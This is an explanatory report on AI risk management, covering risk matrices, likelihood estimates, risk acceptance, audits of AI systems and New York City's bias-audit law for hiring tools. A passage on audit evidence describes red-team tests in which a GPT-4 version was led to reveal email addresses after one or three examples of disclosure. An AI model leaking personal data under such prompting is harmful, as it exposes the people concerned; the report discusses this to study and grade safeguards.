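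However the cells of a risk matrix are coloured, some points in a higher-rated cell will have a lower expected loss than some points in the lower-rated cell next to it. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains why with graphs. If likelihood runs along the bottom and severity up the side, points with the same expected loss lie on a curve that slopes downwards, because severity must fall as likelihood rises to keep the expected loss constant. The cell borders are horizontal and vertical, so they can't follow the curve.

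Cox worked out two rules that a matrix must meet to keep its highest and lowest categories in the right order. No red cell may share an edge with a green one, and none may lie in the bottom row or the left-hand column. The Australian matrix obeys both rules. Cox's full set of conditions permits only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix, with green in the left-hand column and bottom row, red in the top right corner and yellow elsewhere. Both of the retailer's risks would then be green. Cox judges matrices by expected loss, and by that measure the two risks are almost equal, so even a matrix that met all of Cox's conditions would give the retailer no reason to treat them differently.

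The errors are worst when the more likely harms are also the less severe ones. For example, a four-cell matrix might divide risks at a yearly likelihood of 50% and a loss of £500,000. A risk above both thresholds is High, a risk below both is Low, and any other risk is Medium.

| Risk | Yearly likelihood | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | £100,000 | £65,000 | Medium |
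| B | 35% | £400,000 | £140,000 | Low |
| C | 10% | £650,000 | £65,000 | Medium |

B has more than twice the expected loss of the others but the lowest rating. A coin toss would rank B above A half the time, but this matrix never does. Cox calls such a matrix "worse than useless". The pattern is common, and AI products probably fit it because they make small mistakes daily and rarely cause disasters.

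Krisper would abandon matrices. Staff would give a range for each estimate, such as a yearly chance of a leak between 1 in 300 and 1 in 30. A computer would then simulate thousands of possible years and plot the chance of losing more than any given sum. Unlike the matrix, the retailer's plot would show that everyday wrong refunds almost never cost more than £60,000 in a year and that nearly all the chance of losing over £1 million comes from the leak.

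People who defend matrices mostly value them for focusing attention and discussion, rather than for calculating risk. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends them as a quick way to direct attention to the most significant issues without overwhelming senior managers with detail. Julian Talbot (2018) accepts that inexperienced or biased users can get misleading ratings, but finds matrices very effective for getting timely results in a workshop. While arguing over whether a leak is "rare" or "unlikely", the customer service team may learn that the assistant can open every customer's record, which is more useful to know than the rating.

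There is little evidence on either side. Sutherland and colleagues ran two online experiments with 2,699 people in total, using invented flood risks, and found that a matrix did not always help people understand the risks better than text did. Labelling the likelihood steps 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5 helped, because each step stood for a likelihood about five times greater. But the participants were reading a finished matrix, whereas the defenders' claim is about making one. Cox noted in 2008 that little research had tested whether matrices improve decisions.

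The defence works for a matrix that decides what a meeting discusses first, but it is much weaker when the rating determines what happens next. The Australian guidance requires staff to fully assess, change or drop a project with any Medium or High rating, while a project rated Low throughout can go ahead without a full assessment. Staff may therefore never re-examine a risk they wrongly rated Low, whereas wrongly rating one High creates some extra work.

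### Why likelihoods are hard to estimate

Scoring a risk with numbers is better than scoring it with words only if someone can estimate the numbers. The retailer can measure its refund errors. If staff check 20,000 conversations and find ten wrong refunds, the best estimate of the error rate is 1 in 2,000 conversations. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 1 in 4,200 to 1 in 1,100, which puts the yearly cost between £23,000 and £88,000. Checking more conversations would narrow the range.

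The retailer can learn almost nothing from experience about how likely the leak is. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance is below 1 in 100, it would need about 300 years without a leak, or 300 identical assistants running for one year without one. It has one assistant, which may be running on a different model by next year.

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its framework, lists other obstacles to measuring risk, including that a supplier may not disclose how it measured the risks of its model and that laboratory results may not hold in real use. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives a more basic reason for the difficulty. Engineers can predict much of an aeroplane's behaviour because they design it part by part, whereas AI developers fit billions of numbers to data and have no complete blueprint of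 the result.

That leaves expert judgement, which is easier to examine when broken into parts. Touzet and colleagues describe a formula for misuse that multiplies the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. The retailer could do something similar. Someone will almost certainly try to extract customer records this year. The security staff give the attempt a 1-in-20 chance of getting past the assistant's restrictions and, if it does, a 1-in-5 chance of going unnoticed until many records are gone. Multiplying these gives about a 1-in-100 chance of losing many records this way this year.

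This makes each guess open to challenge, and the last one should be challenged because an attacker skilled enough to get past the restrictions is probably also good at avoiding notice. If the chance of going unnoticed is 1 in 2, the yearly risk rises to 2.5% and the expected loss to £125,000. Touzet and colleagues criticise published work on AI risk for often neglecting such links between probabilities.

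*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, cautions that people who know AI risks well may be worse at judging probabilities than practised forecasters, and that those who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. Inside a company, the people estimating risks may well underestimate them, since they often want to launch the product.

People also disagree about severity. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that editors of the AI Incident Database often gave the same incident different severity ratings, and concludes that ranking harms is safer than attaching numbers nobody can support. Krisper's wide ranges still seem better for the retailer, because "1 in 300 to 1 in 30" shows how little the staff know in a way that "rare" doesn't.

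### Harm to people outside the company

Suppose the assistant also wrongly refuses an £80 refund in 1 of every 2,000 conversations. Customers lose £48,000 a year, which the retailer keeps. In the retailer's accounts, this cancels the refunds it paid by mistake, so the expected loss from refund errors falls to zero.

The definition of risk can encourage this kind of accounting. ISO 31000, the general standard behind ISO/IEC 23894, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which many product safety standards follow, defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Touzet and colleagues prefer the Guide 51 definition for advanced AI because the ISO 31000 definition is mainly about risk to the organisation. A retailer whose only objective is profit could leave the refused customers out of its assessment and still apply the ISO 31000 definition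 correctly.

The calculation does include harm to outsiders when it leads to fines, compensation or lost sales for the company. The £5 million estimate for the leak consists of such costs, and includes little or nothing for the fear of a customer whose violent former partner now has their address.

The retailer can correct for this by scoring harm to customers separately instead of converting it into money. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table* does this for public services. In that table, a fault that briefly inconveniences people but denies no one access counts as insignificant, whatever it costs the agency. The retailer therefore adds a third limit, of 150 wrongly refused customers a year.

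### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

In aviation, the permitted likelihood of a failure depends on how severe it would be. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, European rules for aircraft that take off vertically allow a minor failure once in 1,000 flight hours. In the Enhanced category, a catastrophic failure may happen once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

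Nobody can test an aircraft for that long, so engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of its parts. Two independent systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. The retailer cannot easily copy this method. If its checking program runs on the same language model as the assistant, the two will tend to make the same mistakes.

Some safety requirements ignore probability. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. A nuclear plant must stay within fixed limits, such as a maximum fuel temperature, even if a major coolant pipe breaks and the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time. Nuclear engineers also estimate how often the reactor core would be damaged, how likely radioactive material would then be to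 escape, and what harm it would do to people and the environment outside the plant.

AI developers have few numerical risk limits comparable to those in other industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one leading developer 0% for stating its risk tolerance in numbers, because its framework mentioned only "severe harm" without defining it. Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators could set the limits in advance, while developers model the risks and independent experts audit those risk models. They concede that today's AI systems are too opaque for the firm guarantees that other industries give.

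The retailer can still get some firm guarantees from the ordinary software around its model. If the payment system rejects any refund larger than the customer's original payment, that limit holds whatever the model writes.

### Accepting what remains

The retailer's register now has three entries:

| Risk | Before new controls | Treatment | Residual risk | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds paid in error | 600 a year, costing the retailer £48,000 | Program checks refunds against orders | 150 a year, £12,000 | Head of customer service |
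| Refunds wrongly refused | 600 a year, costing customers £48,000 | Clerk reviews every refusal | 120 a year, £9,600 | Head of compliance |
| Large data leak | 1 in 100 a year, £5 million | Assistant sees only the logged-in customer's orders; insurance pays £4 million | 1 in 500 a year, £5 million, of which the retailer pays £1 million | Board |

The person who accepts a risk should have the authority to spend money on reducing it and should not profit from leaving it untreated. The head of customer service runs the refund budget, which saves money whenever a refund is wrongly refused, so someone else accepts that risk.

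The leak shows how a company can meet its own limit without protecting anyone else. Even with the new restriction, the retailer has a 1-in-500 chance of losing £5 million, which breaks its rule about losses above £2 million. Insurance satisfies the rule by cutting the retailer's share of the loss to £1 million, but customers still face a 1-in-500 chance of a leak.

The residual figures also depend on how well the controls work. Staff can measure how many wrong refunds the checking program stops, but the fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500 is a guess based on another guess. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that current practice cannot adequately measure how much safeguards reduce the risks of the most advanced systems. The board should see this uncertainty stated next to the figure it signs off on.

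Acceptance of a risk should also expire. The Digital Transformation Agency requires staff to revalidate an assessment when a system's scope, use or operation changes materially. The retailer should treat a new model from the supplier as such a change. It should do the same if it pays more than 20 refunds in error in a month, since the estimate in the register is about 12.

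## How an AI risk management audit works

The retailer's risk register lists the controls on its assistant, such as a clerk's review of every refused refund. An audit compares evidence with stated criteria to find out whether those controls exist and work.

### Kinds of audit

In an internal audit, the retailer's own staff, or consultants working for it, examine a part of the business that they do not run. ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits at planned intervals. In a customer audit, a buyer examines its supplier. The retailer would like to inspect its model supplier, but a supplier with thousands of customers is unlikely to let each of them do so, so the retailer will probably get a completed questionnaire and a copy of a certificate instead. In an independent audit, an outside body examines the retailer, for example to decide whether it qualifies for a certificate.

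Researchers disagree about how independent an auditor must be to count as external. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) call an auditor "external" if the audited organisation hires it, and reserve "third-party" for those it does not hire, such as regulators and journalists. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) focus on conflicts of interest instead. They consider an outside consultant's audit internal if it lacks strong safeguards against such conflicts.

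Audits also differ in what they examine. A governance audit covers responsibilities and decisions, such as whether the head of compliance had the authority to accept the risk of wrong refusals. A process audit checks whether the clerk really reviews refusals. A system audit tests the assistant itself. The retailer could pass a process audit and still fail a system audit, because a clerk can review every refusal but let nearly all of them stand with little scrutiny.

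Companies use several other checks that people often call audits. An evaluation measures what a system does, such as how often the assistant misstates the returns policy, and doesn't require a passing score to be set beforehand. In a red-team exercise, testers try to make the system misbehave. If a tester talks the assistant into a £500 refund, the retailer learns that this can happen but not how often it will. Lam and colleagues point out that an impact assessment produces an open-ended list of risks, whereas an audit should end with a decision on whether the system meets the requirements. An auditor can use all three as evidence.

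### The SMACTR method

Much of the later work on internal AI audits starts from *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), in which Raji and colleagues set out a method called SMACTR (scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection). They wanted companies to find problems before launch, because outside auditors usually see a system only after it is in use and may already have hurt someone.

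During scoping, the auditors establish what the product is for, whom it could harm and which principles the company has promised to follow. They then identify who built each part and interview those people. They also collect documents, including standard descriptions of the model and its data. In testing, they try to make the product fail, and they estimate how likely and how severe each failure would be. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the company's principles, agree on a plan to reduce the risks, and file a record of the decisions for anyone who has to investigate later. Some of these methods come from aerospace and medical devices, where engineers routinely list the ways a part could fail and the consequences of each failure.

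At the retailer, the worst problem was that the assistant could open every customer's record. An auditor could have found this before launch in the mapping stage alone, by asking the engineers which databases the assistant could reach.

Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors may share their employer's blind spots. They demonstrated the method on an imaginary consulting firm, so the paper doesn't show how often the method would stop a harmful launch.

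### Scope, documents and interviews

The retailer now wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate because a business customer has asked for one. It hires a certification body, a firm that audits management systems and issues certificates. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, can check that the firm is competent and impartial. The accreditation body does this using ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certification bodies, and ISO/IEC 42006, which was published in July 2025 and adds requirements for AI, including what auditors must know about AI systems. Firms without accreditation also sell certificates, so the customer should ask who accredited the retailer's certification body.

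The retailer and the certification body first agree on the scope, which here is the assistant and its connections to the order and payment systems. The criteria are the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 and the retailer's own rules, such as its limit of 150 wrongly refused customers a year. Lam and colleagues argue that the auditor must be able to form an unambiguous opinion on each criterion from the available evidence. For example, "Staff pass every incident ticket to the duty manager within four hours" is a better criterion than "Staff escalate incidents promptly" because two auditors could disagree about what "promptly" means.

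The audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditor mostly reads documents: the AI policy, the risk register, the Statement of Applicability, the impact assessment, the incident response plan and the results of the retailer's own internal audit. If important documents are missing, the retailer is not ready for stage 2, in which the auditor checks whether staff do what the documents describe. These are some of the things the auditor might ask for:

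| The retailer's claim | Evidence the auditor asks for | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk reviews every refusal | Records showing the clerk, the time and the outcome | A policy that tells clerks to do it |
| The checking program stops three-quarters of wrong refunds | The program's logs, and a manual recheck of a sample of refunds | The vendor's brochure |
| The assistant sees only the logged-in customer's orders | The access settings, and a live attempt to open someone else's order | An engineer's assurance |
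| The head of compliance accepted the remaining risk of wrong refusals | A dated approval with the figures it was based on | A signature from the week of the audit |
| The duty manager can switch the assistant off at any hour | The record of a weekend drill | A name in the plan |
| A new model from the supplier triggers a new risk assessment | The supplier's change notices, next to the dates of the assessments | A statement that reviews are "regular" |

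Auditors need to interpret even good records. If one clerk approved 400 refusals in an hour, or one every nine seconds, the records show that someone clicked a button but not that anyone reviewed each case.

Interviews show whether staff know their duties under the documents. The auditor should talk to clerks as well as managers, and ask about particular events. "What did you do the last time the assistant promised a customer something wrong?" is a good question because the auditor can then look for the matching ticket. If a clerk has never heard of the incident log, the auditor has a reason to distrust a log with few entries.

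### What a sample of 30 tickets shows

Auditors rarely have time to read every record, so they take samples. Suppose that staff must escalate every incident ticket to the duty manager, that the log contains 5,000 tickets, and that the auditor checks 30 at random. If staff failed to escalate 5% of the tickets, the chance that all 30 are in order is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, so the auditor has a 79% chance of finding at least one failure. If staff failed to escalate 2%, that chance falls to 45%. The company would then be more likely than not to get a clean report, even though staff had failed to escalate 100 incidents.

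If an auditor finds no failures in a sample of 30 tickets, they can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure when the rate is 2%, the auditor would need to read about 150 tickets. If the rate stays at 2%, there is still about a one in six chance that three yearly samples of 30 will contain no failures.

A single failure is also hard to interpret, because one failure in 30 tickets is compatible with a true failure rate from under 0.1% to about 17%. The auditor can draw more tickets, or find out why staff missed this one, before deciding whether the failure was isolated or part of a pattern.

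This arithmetic holds only if the auditor picks the tickets at random. It doesn't apply if the retailer's staff choose the 30 tickets, or if the auditor chooses them by judgement, as auditors of management systems may do. A ticket sample also misses any incident that nobody logged. To find those, the auditor has to start from other records, for example by taking 30 refusals that customer service later reversed and checking whether each one has a ticket. It also makes sense to read every ticket about a suspected data leak, since a random sample would probably contain none of them.

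### Tests on the assistant

An auditor can test the assistant directly, which Lam and colleagues call direct assessment, or examine the tests that the retailer has already run, which they call indirect verification. Direct assessment makes it harder for an auditor to rubber-stamp a client's work, but indirect verification is cheaper, and certification of management systems relies on it heavily. Lam and colleagues, who all worked for the auditing firm BABL AI, favour indirect verification partly because auditors who run their own tests may be less able to judge impartially whether those tests were any good.

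For a retailer's AI assistant, it seems better to combine a review of the retailer's test methods with new tests. The auditor could ask the assistant 200 new questions, since the retailer may not have submitted the ones the assistant gets wrong.

How much testing is enough depends on what the auditor presumes at the start. Suppose the auditor sends similar refund requests, some in fluent English and some in poor English, to a copy of the assistant connected to fake orders. Cen and Alur propose treating such an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and asks whether the data are strong enough to overturn it. They compare this to the burden of proof in law.

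In the earlier example, the assistant refused 12% of requests from fluent writers and 18% from the others. An auditor who presumed equal treatment and tested 100 requests of each type would miss this gap more than three times out of four, and the retailer would pass. Another auditor might presume a gap of at least three percentage points until the retailer proves otherwise. Under that presumption, 100 requests of each type would usually be too few to clear even an assistant that treated both groups equally, so the retailer would have to pay for a bigger test. If a regulator requires an audit without specifying the presumption, the result depends largely on which one the auditor chooses.

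### Findings, corrections and the certificate

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the auditor grades a nonconformity as major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and as minor otherwise. One ticket that a clerk forgot to escalate would normally be minor. The finding would probably be major if nobody on duty at weekends had the authority to switch the assistant off, or if the retailer had never carried out an internal audit. Several minor nonconformities against the same requirement can add up to a major one, because they suggest a systemic failure.

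These grades describe damage to the management system, not to customers, so an auditor could grade the forgotten ticket as a minor finding even if the incident behind it cost someone £2,000.

The retailer then has to correct each failure and deal with its cause. For the forgotten ticket, the correction is to escalate it now. The corrective action might be to change the software so that staff cannot close a ticket without recording who received it. Before issuing a first certificate, the certification body must verify that the retailer has fixed any major nonconformities, but it only has to accept a plan for fixing minor ones. If it cannot verify the major fixes within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat that stage. Someone who was not on the audit team decides whether to grant the certificate.

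The certificate lasts three years. The certification body returns at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit, which includes checking that the retailer carried out its plans. It audits the whole system again before renewal.

Some audits end with an opinion instead of a certificate. A SOC 2 report, for example, describes a service company's controls over security and related matters, lists the accountant's tests and their results, and gives the accountant's opinion. Readers learn more from the report than from a certificate, but companies usually share it only with customers who agree to keep it confidential.

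The supplier of an AI product may replace the model more than once between annual audits. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, warns that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. One response is to test more often. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new service from the US accountants' body AICPA and the certification company AIUC that combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

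### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

The retailer chooses and pays its certification body and can switch to another next time, so an auditor who finds too many problems may lose a client. Defenders of the arrangement answer that company accounts have long been audited this way and that auditors need a good reputation to stay in business. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after signing off on the accounts of the energy company Enron. The example also supports the critics, because the risk to its reputation did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving those accounts.

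Rules can reduce the conflict of interest. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certification bodies from selling advice on management systems, so they should not audit their own recommendations. Lam and colleagues list other possible safeguards, including legal liability for false assurance and letting the government select the auditor. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and, according to Cen and Alur, bars the same auditor from serving for more than ten years in a row. The most direct remedy is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors, which AI certification does not yet do. Researchers tried this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, with encouraging results.

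### Access to models and data

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should at least have black-box access, meaning the ability to ask a system questions of their choice and see the answers. A bad answer found this way definitely came from the system. The company does not have to reveal its trade secrets, and the auditor can reuse the questions after the model changes. But black-box tests cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. For some audits, Cen and Alur would add other access, such as to the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs. They think full access to the development process is often unnecessary.

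The retailer can give the auditor its refund records, logs and instructions, but not access to the inside of the model, which it doesn't have itself. It can pass on the supplier's certificate or audit report, but then the auditor is relying on someone else's examination, which had a different scope. This hardly matters for refund errors, since the auditor can test the assistant's answers, but it matters a great deal if the auditor wants to know whether the supplier keeps customers' conversations, which can't be established by questioning the assistant.

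Some developers of the most capable models have started to offer outsiders much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's, and that METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says it cannot publish all the relevant information itself because some is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether this approach will create meaningful oversight. One reason for doubt is that a company can withdraw access it granted voluntarily.

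### No agreed standard of evidence

Two competent auditors can reach different verdicts from the same test results. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) count at least 74 published classifications of AI risks and criticize almost all of them for listing risks without explaining how to test for each one and grade the result. They demonstrate their own method on published test results for an early version of GPT-4.

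In those tests, the researchers put people's email addresses into the text the model was working from and then tried to get it to reveal them. It did so in 0% of trials when they simply asked, in 51% after they showed it one example of a model giving an address away, and in 84% after three examples. Galdon Clavell and colleagues convert these rates into severities of 1, 4 and 5 out of 5. They base the overall grade on the worst result, which gives an E, the lowest grade. The average rate, 45%, would have hidden the most useful finding, which is that a single example was often enough to get past the model's protection.

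The reasoning is sensible, but the thresholds are a matter of judgement. The top severity rating starts at a disclosure rate of 60% for addresses in the conversation, but at 30% for personal data the model memorised in training, because the people concerned have no idea the model might reveal it. Another auditor might fail a customer service assistant over a single leaked address. Galdon Clavell and colleagues accept that this could be right in regulated settings, and describe their thresholds as a first attempt. Their company, Eticas, sells audits and has published the thresholds only for worked examples, so outsiders cannot check most of its grading.

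Desai answers this objection by arguing that accountants and security auditors also took decades to develop their standards. Lam and colleagues want to speed up this process by requiring public criteria, accredited auditors and at least partial publication of results. They wrote a set of criteria for New York City's law on hiring tools. Public criteria would let people see which auditor had been lenient, even though some thresholds could still be wrong.

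### Certificates mistaken for proof of safety

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that an auditor, working from samples, found that a company manages its AI risks as the standard requires, within a stated scope. It does not show that the company's AI products give correct answers, although a shopper who sees "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" beside a retailer's chat window may assume so. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a company may not put the certification mark on a product or use it in any way that suggests the product itself is certified. A badge beside the chat window would probably break that rule.

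Misuse of a certificate is not a reason to reject audits, but readers can only interpret a certificate correctly if they know what the auditor examined. Desai wants reports to state who did the work, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. According to Lam and colleagues, most AI audits are never published, often because of confidentiality agreements. The retailer could publish its scope, sample sizes and nonconformities voluntarily, but it would look worse than competitors who published nothing, which is a good argument for making publication compulsory.

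### The auditors promised under the White House Accord

All of these problems affect the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on the most capable models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external "auditor or evaluator", and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The Accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties.

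On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards exist. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

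The audit criteria are also unclear. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. A system can work as intended and still cause harm if its designers intended the wrong thing or never considered the people affected. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the companies being audited will help write the criteria.

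Desai objects that the Accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai heads a firm that sells accredited AI audits and so has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but the criticism is correct.

Evaluators have proposed their own rules. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes that AI companies should not own or govern evaluators, and that evaluators should have full editorial control, accept no payment contingent on their findings, and have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. The last condition could be awkward in practice. For example, Anthropic is working with the consultancy Accenture as one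 of its evaluators, and the two companies have had a commercial partnership since December 2025.

Some US states are turning parts of this into law. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on several of the bills, reports that Illinois now requires developers of the most capable models to have independent audits every year and sets rules on access and publication. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing for AI auditors. California has passed a law that creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering an AI audit. A companion law requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and these groups will have to settle much of what the Accord leaves open.

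## What New York City's mandatory audits of hiring tools showed

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of software that employers use to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. The city has enforced it since 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It is also the best-documented test of mandatory audits, because two groups of researchers and the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, have examined the results.

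### What the law requires

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped build the tool. The city does not keep a list of approved auditors.

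Whether the law covers a tool depends on how much weight the employer gives it. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) applies the law if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose the retailer opens a shop in New York and buys software that scores applicants for sales jobs. If the score counts for 60% of the decision and an interview for 40%, the retailer needs an audit. If it reverses the weights and never uses the score to overrule the interviewer, it doesn't need one, even though the same software may be just as biased.

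The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who advance, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but the law does not require them for age or disability.

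A ratio of 0.8 is exactly at the threshold of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US agencies use to spot possible discrimination. They generally treat a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages that group. If one fewer woman had advanced in the example, the ratio would have been 0.78.

Local Law 144 does not adopt this or any other threshold. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of questions and answers for employers, explains that the law requires no specific action after a bad result, though other laws against discrimination still apply. A sample audit in the city's rule covers an invented tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Only 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, which gives the women a ratio of 0.33. An employer could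 publish that result and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144.

A pass mark would have been hard to set because many of the groups are small. In another of the city's sample audits, only Native American women have a ratio below 0.8. The tool selected 7 of the 17, which gives a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. A tool that treated them exactly like the most selected group would still produce a ratio below 0.8 by chance about one time in four. The auditor could also leave out this ratio, because the rule allows that for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided the summary still gives the group's numbers and the reason.

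### Few published audits

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators act as job seekers and look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

Those figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer with no audit that the students could find may not use a hiring tool, or may have decided that its tool is out of scope. It may have notified applicants by email, or posted the audit somewhere the students did not look. But it may also have never heard of the law, be using the tool while it looks for an auditor, or have hidden a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell whether the others are breaking the law.

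Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination case can cost far more, and a published impact ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiffs. The published audits may therefore come mainly from employers with good results. Gerchick and colleagues note that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in Wright's sample were above 0.8.

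### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues searched for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The search took a six-person team hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central register and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had published one. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report, though the law doesn't cover all such software.

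In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier sample, in which 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because each report in that sample contained about 30 ratios. If every ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 70% of such reports would contain at least one that did. A single low ratio is therefore weak evidence against a tool, especially when the group is small. All the low ratios Gerchick and colleagues found involved race or ethnicity, alone or combined with sex.

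A bigger problem is that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for most applicants. Auditors must leave these people out of the calculation and report how many they left out. The city does not let auditors estimate a person's race or sex, for example with software.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much the missing people could matter. For each group, they assumed that everyone with missing data belonged to it, and recalculated its selection rate as if the tool had rejected all of them, then as if it had advanced all of them. Suppose the retailer's tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and that another 20 applicants did not state their sex. With the men's rate held at 50%, the possible results for women include these:

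| The 20 applicants of unknown sex | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the rule requires | 45 of 100, or 45% | 0.90 |
| Ten are women, all rejected | 45 of 110, or 41% | 0.82 |
| All are women, all rejected | 45 of 120, or 37.5% | 0.75 |
| All are women, all advanced | 65 of 120, or 54% | 1.08 |

The retailer would publish 0.90, but the true figure could be below 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues did this for the real audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing people had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. These percentages show how often the published ratio is inconclusive, not how many tools discriminate.

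Some audits contained little information about the tool in use. The law lets auditors use test data when there are too few real results, and 16% of the reports did so. In some cases the auditors produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, which does not show how a tool treats real people. The law also lets auditors pool results from several employers. Reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies, appeared to include results from the same underlying analyses. An applicant to one of those companies could not tell how much of the data came from that company.

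One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when data on race or sex was missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### How the city enforced the law

The Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025, covering July 2023 to June 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement ineffective. The city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential ones.

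The consultants Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already posted audits, published by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that the city's checks were poor, but it can't show how many employers failed to post a required audit.

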